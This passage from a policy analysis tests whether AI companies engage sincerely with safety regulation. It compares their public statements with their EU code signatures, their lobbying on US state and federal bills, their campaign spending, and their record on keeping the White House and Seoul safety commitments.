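Others made similar charges. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few US companies were pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 participants. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) reports complaints from members of the European Parliament that early drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had passed.

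The experts who drafted the safety chapter said it drew on feedback from companies, civil society and independent specialists. They said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The Commission emphasised the drafters' independence and the number of participants. In these statements, neither the drafters nor the Commission addressed whether companies had better access than everyone else.

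Industry groups criticised even the later versions of the code. The CCIA, a technology lobby group, told Euronews that "serious issues remain" in the third draft. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found the final code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but still too bureaucratic. Google's president of global affairs said the final version suited Europe's economic ambitions better than earlier ones, according to Digital Watch's *Google backs EU AI Code but warns against slowing innovation*. The Bitkom and Google comments are fairly good evidence that the text moved in the direction industry wanted.

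The charge of unequal access is well supported, since the drafts mention the separate workshops. The charge of dilution is partly right. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called the third draft "considerably diluted" from the first, and the code did retreat on fundamental rights. But outside evaluation stayed in despite a determined campaign against it, and harmful manipulation remained among the risks that companies must address. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, had warned of a "meaningless document" that would merely legitimise what companies already did. The final text commits signatories to more than that. A stricter code might have been safer on paper, but it might have changed the leading companies' conduct less if they had refused to sign it.

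### Who signed, who refused and who signed in part

On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

*Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Google signed while repeating its concern that Europe's AI rules could hold back innovation. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Microsoft signed even though it had made almost the same objection in its February and April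 papers. A company's stated view of the text is therefore a poor guide to whether it will sign.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports the company's statement that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, and show that it does by means other than the code.

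A partial signature can reveal more than a full one. Spence argued that job applicants cannot show much about themselves if they have too few acts to choose from. A code that companies must accept or reject as a whole gives them two options, while three separate chapters give them eight. By signing only the safety chapter, xAI indicated that it objected more to the copyright and transparency chapters. But this does not show how much xAI cares about safety, since it may have found the safety chapter easy to follow or expected the copyright chapter to cause trouble over its training data.

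Signing was less of a burden for companies than it might seem, because the Act applies to them whether or not they sign. Signatories also got more legal certainty, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledged that they might need time to carry out all the measures. Genuine and strategic companies both had good reasons to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of which kind a company is.

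Days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). On 24 August, the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies' answers should reveal more than their signatures, because the companies have to describe what they actually do. The more than 180 signatories mentioned in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) signed a different code, which covers labelling AI-generated content.

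### Whether a refusal tells observers more

Meta's refusal to sign the code is not necessarily more informative than Google's signature just because it was more unusual. If 90% of genuine companies and 90% of strategic ones sign, a refusal is rare but doesn't help distinguish between them. A company might refuse because it wants to avoid safety work, objects to the copyright chapter, or thinks its own methods are better.

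Refusing to sign the code makes a company's objection more believable. Meta gave up legal certainty and invited closer scrutiny, which it is unlikely to have done over a minor complaint. Microsoft gave up nothing by making a similar objection, so an official could not tell from its papers how much the disputed measures mattered to it. A refusal also makes clear to officials that they must ask for other proof of compliance, while a signature may tempt them to check less.

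But if CADE's account is right, Meta's refusal was not wholly candid, because Meta was one of the companies with privileged access to the drafting. A company with such access can help weaken a text and then decline to sign it. It gives nothing in return for the concessions, and its competitors who sign make weaker promises. An observer should therefore score the requests of companies that refused to sign as well as those of companies that signed.

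## Public positions compared with lobbying and campaign money

A company that loses an argument over one text can try again elsewhere, and in the United States it has many chances. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and the states are writing their own. An observer who scores only a company's requests on a single draft, as with the EU code, will miss most of this activity.

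A wider test compares what a company says in public with what it and its trade associations ask legislators for, and with which candidates its money supports. A company that wants safer rules should support roughly the same rules in each case. A strategic participant uses public statements to gain credit, and lobbying and campaign money to get weaker rules, so its positions should diverge.

The observer has to compare a company's public positions with its lobbying and campaign money on the same subject. A company that calls for outside testing of AI models and also lobbies for cheaper electricity hasn't contradicted itself. The observer also has to check dates, since a company may honestly change its mind between a speech and a vote.

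### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap, a research group that informs investors, already runs a test of this kind on climate policy. According to its *Methodology for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, two analysts scoring the same company should reach identical results. Analysts collect evidence from government consultations, social media and press reports. LobbyMap, its public database, excludes evidence more than five years old and gives the most weight to the most recent.

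The analysts compare each piece of evidence with a benchmark and score it from −2 to +2. In InfluenceMap's examples, a statement supporting renewable energy legislation earns +1, while a letter to a policymaker in support of emissions standards earns +2. The results go into an Organisation Score for the company's own conduct. A separate Relationship Score covers its industry associations.

InfluenceMap's *About our Scores* describes a third measure, engagement intensity, which runs from 1 to 100 and doesn't depend on which side a company is on. A company above 12 is actively lobbying, and one above 25 is doing so heavily or strategically. InfluenceMap gives no Organisation Score to a company below 5, which keeps one that has only made a few supportive statements from ranking above one that has fought for a law and made some compromises.

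An observer could do the same for AI. Suppose a company's chief executive calls for outside testing in a speech (+1) and its website praises the idea (+1). The company then asks a government consultation to make testing optional (−1) and urges a governor to veto a bill that requires it (−2). The observer counts each of the last two items twice, because they could change a law. The weighted average is (1 + 1 − 2 − 4) / 6, or −0.67. One way to turn this into a percentage is

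percentage = 100 × (average score + 2) / 4

which gives 33%. But the company's public statements alone would score 75%, and its requests to officials 12.5%. For detecting strategic participation, the gap between those two figures is more useful than the combined score. A company that opposed testing everywhere would score badly overall and show no gap.

Trade associations need a separate score because their positions can differ from their members' positions, as they did in the facial recognition talks. Membership alone is weak evidence, since companies join associations for many reasons and can't control every letter an association sends. Membership is stronger evidence if the company sits on the association's board, knows what the association is asking for on a particular bill, and never publicly disagrees.

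The harder problem is finding a benchmark. InfluenceMap can measure a climate policy against the recommendations of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body that governments set up, but AI policy has no equivalent. One possible benchmark is a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent to Senate leaders in September. The groups wanted, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further.

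Those are campaigners' demands, and a company could reject them for legitimate reasons. They are also strict. The revised FRONTIER Act, one of the three main federal bills, would fail the first because it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Scoring a company separately on each demand is probably better than adding the results together, because a reader who rejects one demand can still use the other scores.

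### What the chemical industry advertised and what it lobbied for

The Chemical Manufacturers Association advertised its Responsible Care programme with the line "We want you to know". Its former president said the industry was asking people to track its performance rather than trust it. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), written for the campaigning organisation US Public Interest Research Group, compared these statements with the association's lobbying.

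The association had opposed the 1986 law that made plants report their toxic releases. According to LaPlante, the industry lobbied Congress between 1994 and 1998 to remove 90% of the chemicals from the reporting list and to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from collecting data on how plants used chemicals. When the agency proposed adding 286 chemicals to the list, the association sued over 152 of them.

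Her group's volunteers also telephoned 187 plants belonging to members, in 25 states, with seven basic questions about chemicals. They got all seven answers from 42 plants (22%), and at 72 others they couldn't reach anyone who would answer. The calls are the weakest part of the report, because a plant that handles telephone enquiries badly may still be open with its neighbours.

Political action committees (PACs, which collect and donate campaign money) belonging to 84 of the association's member companies had given congressional candidates $31 million since 1989. Senators who voted against expanding the reporting law received almost three times as much from these committees as those who voted for it. The companies may have bought votes, or they may have given to senators who already agreed with them. The difference matters less for judging the companies than for judging the senators, because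 in both cases the money helped opponents of disclosure.

LaPlante was campaigning for a bill to expand reporting, and a chemical company could have worried about revealing trade secrets. But the contradiction was unusually direct, since the industry was inviting the public to track it while lobbying to limit the data needed to do so. If the lobbying had succeeded, King and Lenox and later researchers would have had much less data to test the programme with.

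The political scientist Michael Givel studied the industry's internal documents and concluded in 2007 that the programme's main goal was to change public opinion while the industry opposed stricter laws. Internal documents are better evidence of purpose than lobbying records, but outsiders seldom see them while a decision is still open. Even if Givel is right about the programme's purpose, it may still have improved safety, since accidents at members' plants seem to have fallen.

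### Where AI companies stood on particular bills

The table covers four state measures and the question of federal preemption. SB 1047, the earliest, would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let California sue over serious harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

| Measure | In favour | Against, or asking for changes | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Companies' letters |
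| California SB 53 (law, 2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Anthropic's announcement; OpenAI's letter to the governor |
| New York RAISE Act (signed, 2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had agreed a narrower version | A campaign group funded partly by OpenAI's president opposed the sponsor's run for Congress | Statements to the press; campaign spending |
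| Massachusetts independent evaluations (pending, 2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Public statements; press reports of OpenAI's letters |
| Federal preemption of state frontier AI laws | OpenAI, in 2025 proposals to the White House; Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 | Anthropic's framework of June 2026, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's own proposals | Published proposals; a leaked draft |

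The timing of a company's support matters as much as the support itself. OpenAI expressed approval of the RAISE Act after the governor had settled the text, so its approval could no longer affect the outcome. A letter sent before a vote can still affect the outcome, and it also exposes the company to blame from its allies. An observer should therefore give little weight to praise for a law that has already passed.

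Anthropic gave hedged support to SB 1047 before the governor's decision. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company had helped influence the amendments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. One could read this as Anthropic weakening a bill and taking credit for supporting the remainder, or as Anthropic improving the chances of a bill that its competitors were trying to kill. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody can test either reading by looking at the law's effects.

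Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, while saying that it would prefer federal rules. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators had already narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, partly by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The endorsement alone therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept compulsory outside checks. The dispute in Massachusetts provides better evidence because it is mainly about such checks.

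### The dispute over independent evaluators in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that included rules for the largest AI developers. The Senate's amendment text, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following the law. Separately, each would have independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of its models at least every 120 days.

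The evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted safety documents. They could not depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions. The company could pay them at market rates, but their pay could not depend on what they found. They would publish a version of their report within 30 days of delivering it.

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred the Illinois law, under which an outside auditor checks once a year whether a company is following its own safety guidelines and making the required disclosures. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

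OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. But the amendment does not make companies wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. The reviews could still slow a company indirectly, because its engineers would have to help the evaluators several times a year.

Fowler also argued that inconsistent state rules create confusion without adding safety. Companies do spend more to comply with different rules, but a second state could reduce that cost by accepting the evaluation report used in the first. The need for consistency also doesn't explain why Illinois's weaker rule should be the common one.

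Google objected more specifically that no testing standards exist yet, so results and compliance would be uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The timetable partly supports this objection. Evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the state attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish standards for qualified evaluators. A company could therefore have to choose an evaluator before those standards were published.

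A later start date would fix that flaw. But when OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August, it asked them to copy the Illinois law, and doing so would remove the independent evaluation of risk altogether. A request that goes so far beyond the stated objection is some evidence that the company dislikes the duty itself. OpenAI has since said it wants independent assessments at federal level, which is an honest alternative if it supports a federal bill that requires them.

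Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluation requirement is more informative than its endorsement of SB 53, because the requirement would make Anthropic open its own models to evaluators. The signal is still limited, because a company that already works with outside evaluators would spend less to comply than a competitor starting from nothing, and the state could not stop a release whatever the evaluators found. Anthropic may also have expected the provision to fail, since the House version of the bill contains no such rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). In early December negotiators were still trying to reconcile the two versions, with a deadline of 5 January.

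### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

On 10 June 2026 Amodei proposed giving governments the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A company risks little by proposing a rule that no legislature is about to adopt, so these ideas are weaker evidence of genuine participation than they look.

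In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) analysed the draft for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The draft and the June framework cover several of the same subjects, so they allow the closest available comparison between an AI company's public position and what it asked legislators for.

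| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a dangerous model | Government should have legal authority to do it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which owes no deference to the department or to evaluators |
| Outside evaluators | Names evaluator licensing as a task Congress might take on | Compulsory evaluation, but evaluators certify themselves and need no licence |
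| State laws | Override them only if the federal regime matches the framework's strongest measures | Override state frontier AI laws, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

The differences are mostly in one direction. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. It would override state frontier AI laws, so it could presumably have displaced the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic had praised two months earlier.

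There is a case that Anthropic was sincere. It had already asked for safeguards against overbroad government discretion in its June framework, so supporting a role for the courts was not in itself a reversal. Hashim writes that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, which would give it an honest reason to fear an agency with unchecked power. He also says the draft has better provisions than the original FRONTIER Act on security, models escaping containment and automated AI research. The draft's preemption clause was mostly similar to the one in that bill, which had sponsors from both parties.

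After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Imprecise drafting could explain the preemption clause but not the self-certified evaluators, since a drafter who wanted licensing could have included it.

The draft is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic wanted less from Congress in October than it had called for in June, at least on the provisions that would constrain it most. It is weaker evidence of strategic participation, since the draft would still have required outside evaluations that federal law did not, and a company may ask for less because it doesn't expect a stronger bill to pass. Hashim responds that incidents involving AI agents over the summer had made stronger laws easier to pass, so it was the wrong time for a weaker bill.

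Outsiders could make this comparison only because someone leaked the text. Observers know much less about what OpenAI, Google and Meta have privately proposed to Congress, and the lack of a leak is not evidence that those proposals match the companies' public positions.

Opposition to a federal bill is also hard to interpret without reading the bill. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described the Great American AI Act, an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, as the best federal safety framework yet proposed. But Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. A company could have opposed it out of concern for safety, which a record of its opposition alone would not show.

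### What lobbying totals can show

US companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects it covers, but not which changes they asked for. Germany's lobbying register, which published Microsoft's papers on the EU code, is far more useful for this test.

POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

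Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives figures for four companies in the first half of the year.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
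| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Spending is better treated as a version of InfluenceMap's engagement intensity, a measure of how much a company cares about policy but not of what it wants. Treating spending as a sign of hostility to regulation would make Anthropic look more hostile than OpenAI, which doesn't fit their positions on state bills.

Lobbying totals combine spending on many subjects. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the issues on which Anthropic lobbied in the second quarter. A company could spend most of its lobbying budget on chip exports and very little on safety rules, and the total would not show this.

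Campaign spending in 2026 included money on both sides of AI regulation, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaigning group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Campaign money can show a donor's aims more clearly than lobbying totals because it supports or opposes a named candidate. Most of it went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

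Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total helps the Center argue for tighter limits on election spending, but it is much less useful for judging a particular company, because it combines money from companies and individuals who wanted different things.

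Sludge (2026), an outlet that reports on money in politics, gave a breakdown in February of the main groups' funds or spending plans.

| Group | Funds or planned spending | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | A large part from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |
| Groups funded by Meta | $65 million | The company |
| Groups funded by Anthropic | $20 million | The company |

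Two of these donor groups took opposite sides in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Everything-PR's *AI's $27M Super PAC War in NY-12* (2026) estimates that AI super PACs spent about $26–27 million on the race, with groups linked to Anthropic backing him and one tied to Brockman opposing him. Bores lost 39.1% to 35.0%. The result cannot show how much the money mattered, since both sides spent heavily and voters had other reasons for their choices.

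Anthropic's spending matched its public support for state safety laws. The $20 million was company money, so Anthropic's leaders can hardly disown it. The spending is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, though it may be a small price for a company that expects a friendly legislator to help it for years.

OpenAI is a harder case. The company expressed support for the RAISE Act, but a group that its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund then spent money against the Act's sponsor. Brockman was entitled to spend his own money, and other executives may have disagreed with him. But he helps decide what OpenAI does, and he signed the White House accord on its behalf in September. His donations are therefore evidence of what one of its leaders wants, even if they aren't evidence of a company decision.

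It is reasonable to record executives' donations separately from the company's own score, as InfluenceMap does with trade associations. The observer can then check whether the company distanced itself from the spending and whether its lobbyists asked for the same things as the campaign group. Investors' donations should count for even less, because a developer can't be expected to answer for every investor. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for example, also gave to the industry's groups, and their venture capital firm invests in many AI companies.

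Donations may also have no connection with safety rules. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the two largest AI groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress by the end of June. Donors presumably backed some of them for their views on data centres, tax or China. Spending on a contest like the one in New York, where the candidate had sponsored a specific AI law, is a much better test of a donor's position on safety rules than total spending.

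### Whether safety rules protect their supporters

When Amodei asked for government power to block models, Axios predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Laws such as the RAISE Act spare small developers the heaviest duties, which weakens the simplest version of the dominance accusation, that only rich companies can afford to comply. A more plausible version is that a large company that already does what a bill requires could use the bill to burden another large company that doesn't.

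OpenAI is open to a similar charge. A single national standard would reduce its costs, and if that standard resembled the Illinois law, the company would also avoid the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. OpenAI may sincerely want consistent rules even if they would also save it a lot of money.

An observer can make progress by looking at who would bear the cost of each provision, instead of asking whether a company supports "regulation".

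| Provision | Who bears most of the cost | What support from a leading developer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Companies that have none | Little, because the leaders already publish them |
| Frequent outside evaluation | Companies unused to outside evaluators | Something, especially if the company has resisted evaluators before |
| Fines tied to global revenue | The largest companies, if they break the rules | Something, unless the company expects weak enforcement |
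| Government power to block a release | Whoever has the most capable model | A good deal, if officials could use the power in practice |
| Liability for what AI agents do | Companies with the most agents in use | A good deal, because the company cannot know the cost in advance |

Anthropic's June proposals included two of these provisions, fines tied to global revenue and a government power to block deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company trying only to burden its competitors would have had little reason to ask for either, since both could hurt it badly. The court procedure in Anthropic's October draft weakens this argument, because a blocking power that officials can seldom use is much less of a threat to a leading developer.

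Support for limits on the pace of development is harder to interpret. The SAFE AI Act, one of the federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would let a government body require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. A leading company might welcome such a limit, even though it would seem to restrict the fastest-moving company most, because the leader stays ahead if everyone has to slow down equally. Support would reveal more if the limit applied first to the most capable models and let other companies catch up.

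The three bills now before Congress should be a clearer test of both companies than the state disputes have been. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would have independent organisations evaluate models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

OpenAI has said it wants independent assessments at the federal level, and each bill offers some form of outside assessment. If its real concern is conflicting state laws, it can support the evaluations and ask Congress to add preemption. If it opposes the evaluations too, its argument against Massachusetts will look like an excuse. Anthropic can support a blocking power that can be used without first persuading a court, or explain which limits on that power it would accept.

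In early December, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A company could say that whether it supported all three bills or lobbied against all of them.

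## Whether AI companies do what they promised

A company's promises about its own conduct are easier to test than its statements about proposed laws, because outsiders can wait and see whether it keeps them. But evidence is hard to find. Chemical plants had to report their toxic releases, whereas most of what outsiders know about safety work at AI companies comes from documents the companies chose to publish.

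### Turning a promise into a score

The 2023 White House commitments are three pages long and include no test of whether a company has kept them. For example, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean anything from hiring one more person to letting the team block a product. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this text to score the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

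The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and wrote criteria for a yes. To get a yes for trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did. The researchers accepted only evidence that a company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company's overall score is the percentage of the 30 indicators it satisfied.

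A scoring criterion can require less than the promise it measures. Companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" that matched the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets, but the criterion requires only that a company run an insider threat detection programme for its models or AI services. The table gives the results for four companies.

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
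|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme | 1 |
| Amazon | Nothing specific to its Nova models | 0 |
| Salesforce | It sells insider threat detection, but did not clearly say that it protects its own AI systems this way | 0 |
| Palantir | It does not develop frontier models | 1, by default |

Anthropic's point is evidence that it has a programme, but not that the programme is robust. Amazon may have one too, despite its zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to explain how it detects theft. Three marks (kept, broken and unknown) would have been clearer than two, and many of the zeros would have become unknowns.

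The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. The researchers also refined their criteria while scoring, after seeing some of the evidence. A gap of a few percentage points between two companies therefore means little.

### Which White House promises companies kept

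Companies scored an average of 53% in the later version of the paper and 52% in the first. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. Average scores for the eight commitments varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
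| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the first version) |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The later average of 23% is higher mostly because the researchers gave Palantir full marks by default. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, so the original 17% is the better summary of what companies disclosed.

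The same rule inflates the score in the top row. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they automatically got all four points for marking such content. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Palantir got seven of its 14 points automatically, and without the indicators that did not apply to it, its score falls from 47% to 30%. Anthropic got four points this way, and its score falls only from 80% to 77%.

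All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published evaluations of severe safety risks. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, so companies would probably have done that without a promise. Similarly, chemical companies in Responsible Care seem to have improved most where the improvement also saved them money. An overall score hides this difference because it counts advertising a model's abilities and disclosing its dangers equally.

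Companies could also earn points for things they had done before making the commitments. The researchers' automated search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first seven companies signed. The researchers also did not score similar companies that had not signed, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

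### Why the first signatories scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues also found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. These two findings largely overlap.

| Signed | Member of the Forum | Companies | Average score |
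|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yes | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
| July 2023 | No | Inflection | 37% |
| September 2023 | No | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024 | No | Apple | 13% |

Inflection is the only company that signed with the first group but did not join the Forum, and it scored below the second group's average. One company is too small a sample to show whether signing early is itself a sign of commitment, but Inflection's score doesn't support that idea.

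Members earned some of their points just by joining the Forum, because the researchers counted joining as evidence on two indicators about sharing information. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and other companies is still 30 percentage points, down from 34. The Forum has also published guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments, which may have helped its members.

Company size does not fully explain the scores. Four of the six members are among the world's largest companies, but so are Apple and Nvidia, which scored 13% and 50%. Anthropic was far smaller than either and scored 80%. Apple was at a disadvantage because it signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The September signatories had more than 15 months, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for them.

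The companies' line of business is probably the best explanation. All six members develop leading general-purpose models, the kind the White House had in mind. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available. When the September group signed, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model, which brought in companies that mainly sell software built on AI. Promises about self-replicating models or stolen weights had little to do with some of these companies' products.

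Early joiners also did better in Climate Challenge, but they were all power companies and faced the same basic task. The White House results mostly separate frontier developers from everyone else. Differences among the six members are more useful for judging intentions. Meta, for example, scored zero on protecting model weights, while Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67%. But Meta let people download the weights of Llama, its flagship model at the time, so even that comparison is imperfect.

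### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. This promise is much easier to score than the White House ones because it specifies a document and a deadline.

About a week after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This test is strict, because a company could fail it by publishing an incomplete framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the companies that had published frameworks by late 2025.

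| Result | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies in the last two rows as having failed to honour the commitment. That is fair for the six in the bottom row, which had promised to publish something by a certain date and published nothing. It is less clearly fair for IBM, which summarised the AI governance it already had, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

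The deadline seems to have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced more than half of the frontier AI safety policies in 2025, though some of these companies may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act. Some signatories were also promising what they had already done. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, well before Seoul.

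Besides publishing a framework, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them and give specific examples, according to the text of the commitments reproduced by AGORA. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. They found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Still, a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" for "significantly dangerous" models has met the deadline without giving anyone a way to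 hold it to the promise.

Some gaps in what companies publish may be legitimate. The Seoul text lets a company withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The company should still share those details with trusted bodies such as its own government. A reader of the public version can't tell whether the company has shared them privately or has nothing to share.

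### Access for government testers and the timing of reports

At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the institute that access by late April 2024. This is better evidence than a missing document, because the institute would know whether it had received a model. But the report covers less than six months, and a company that released no major model in that time would have had no model to provide for testing.

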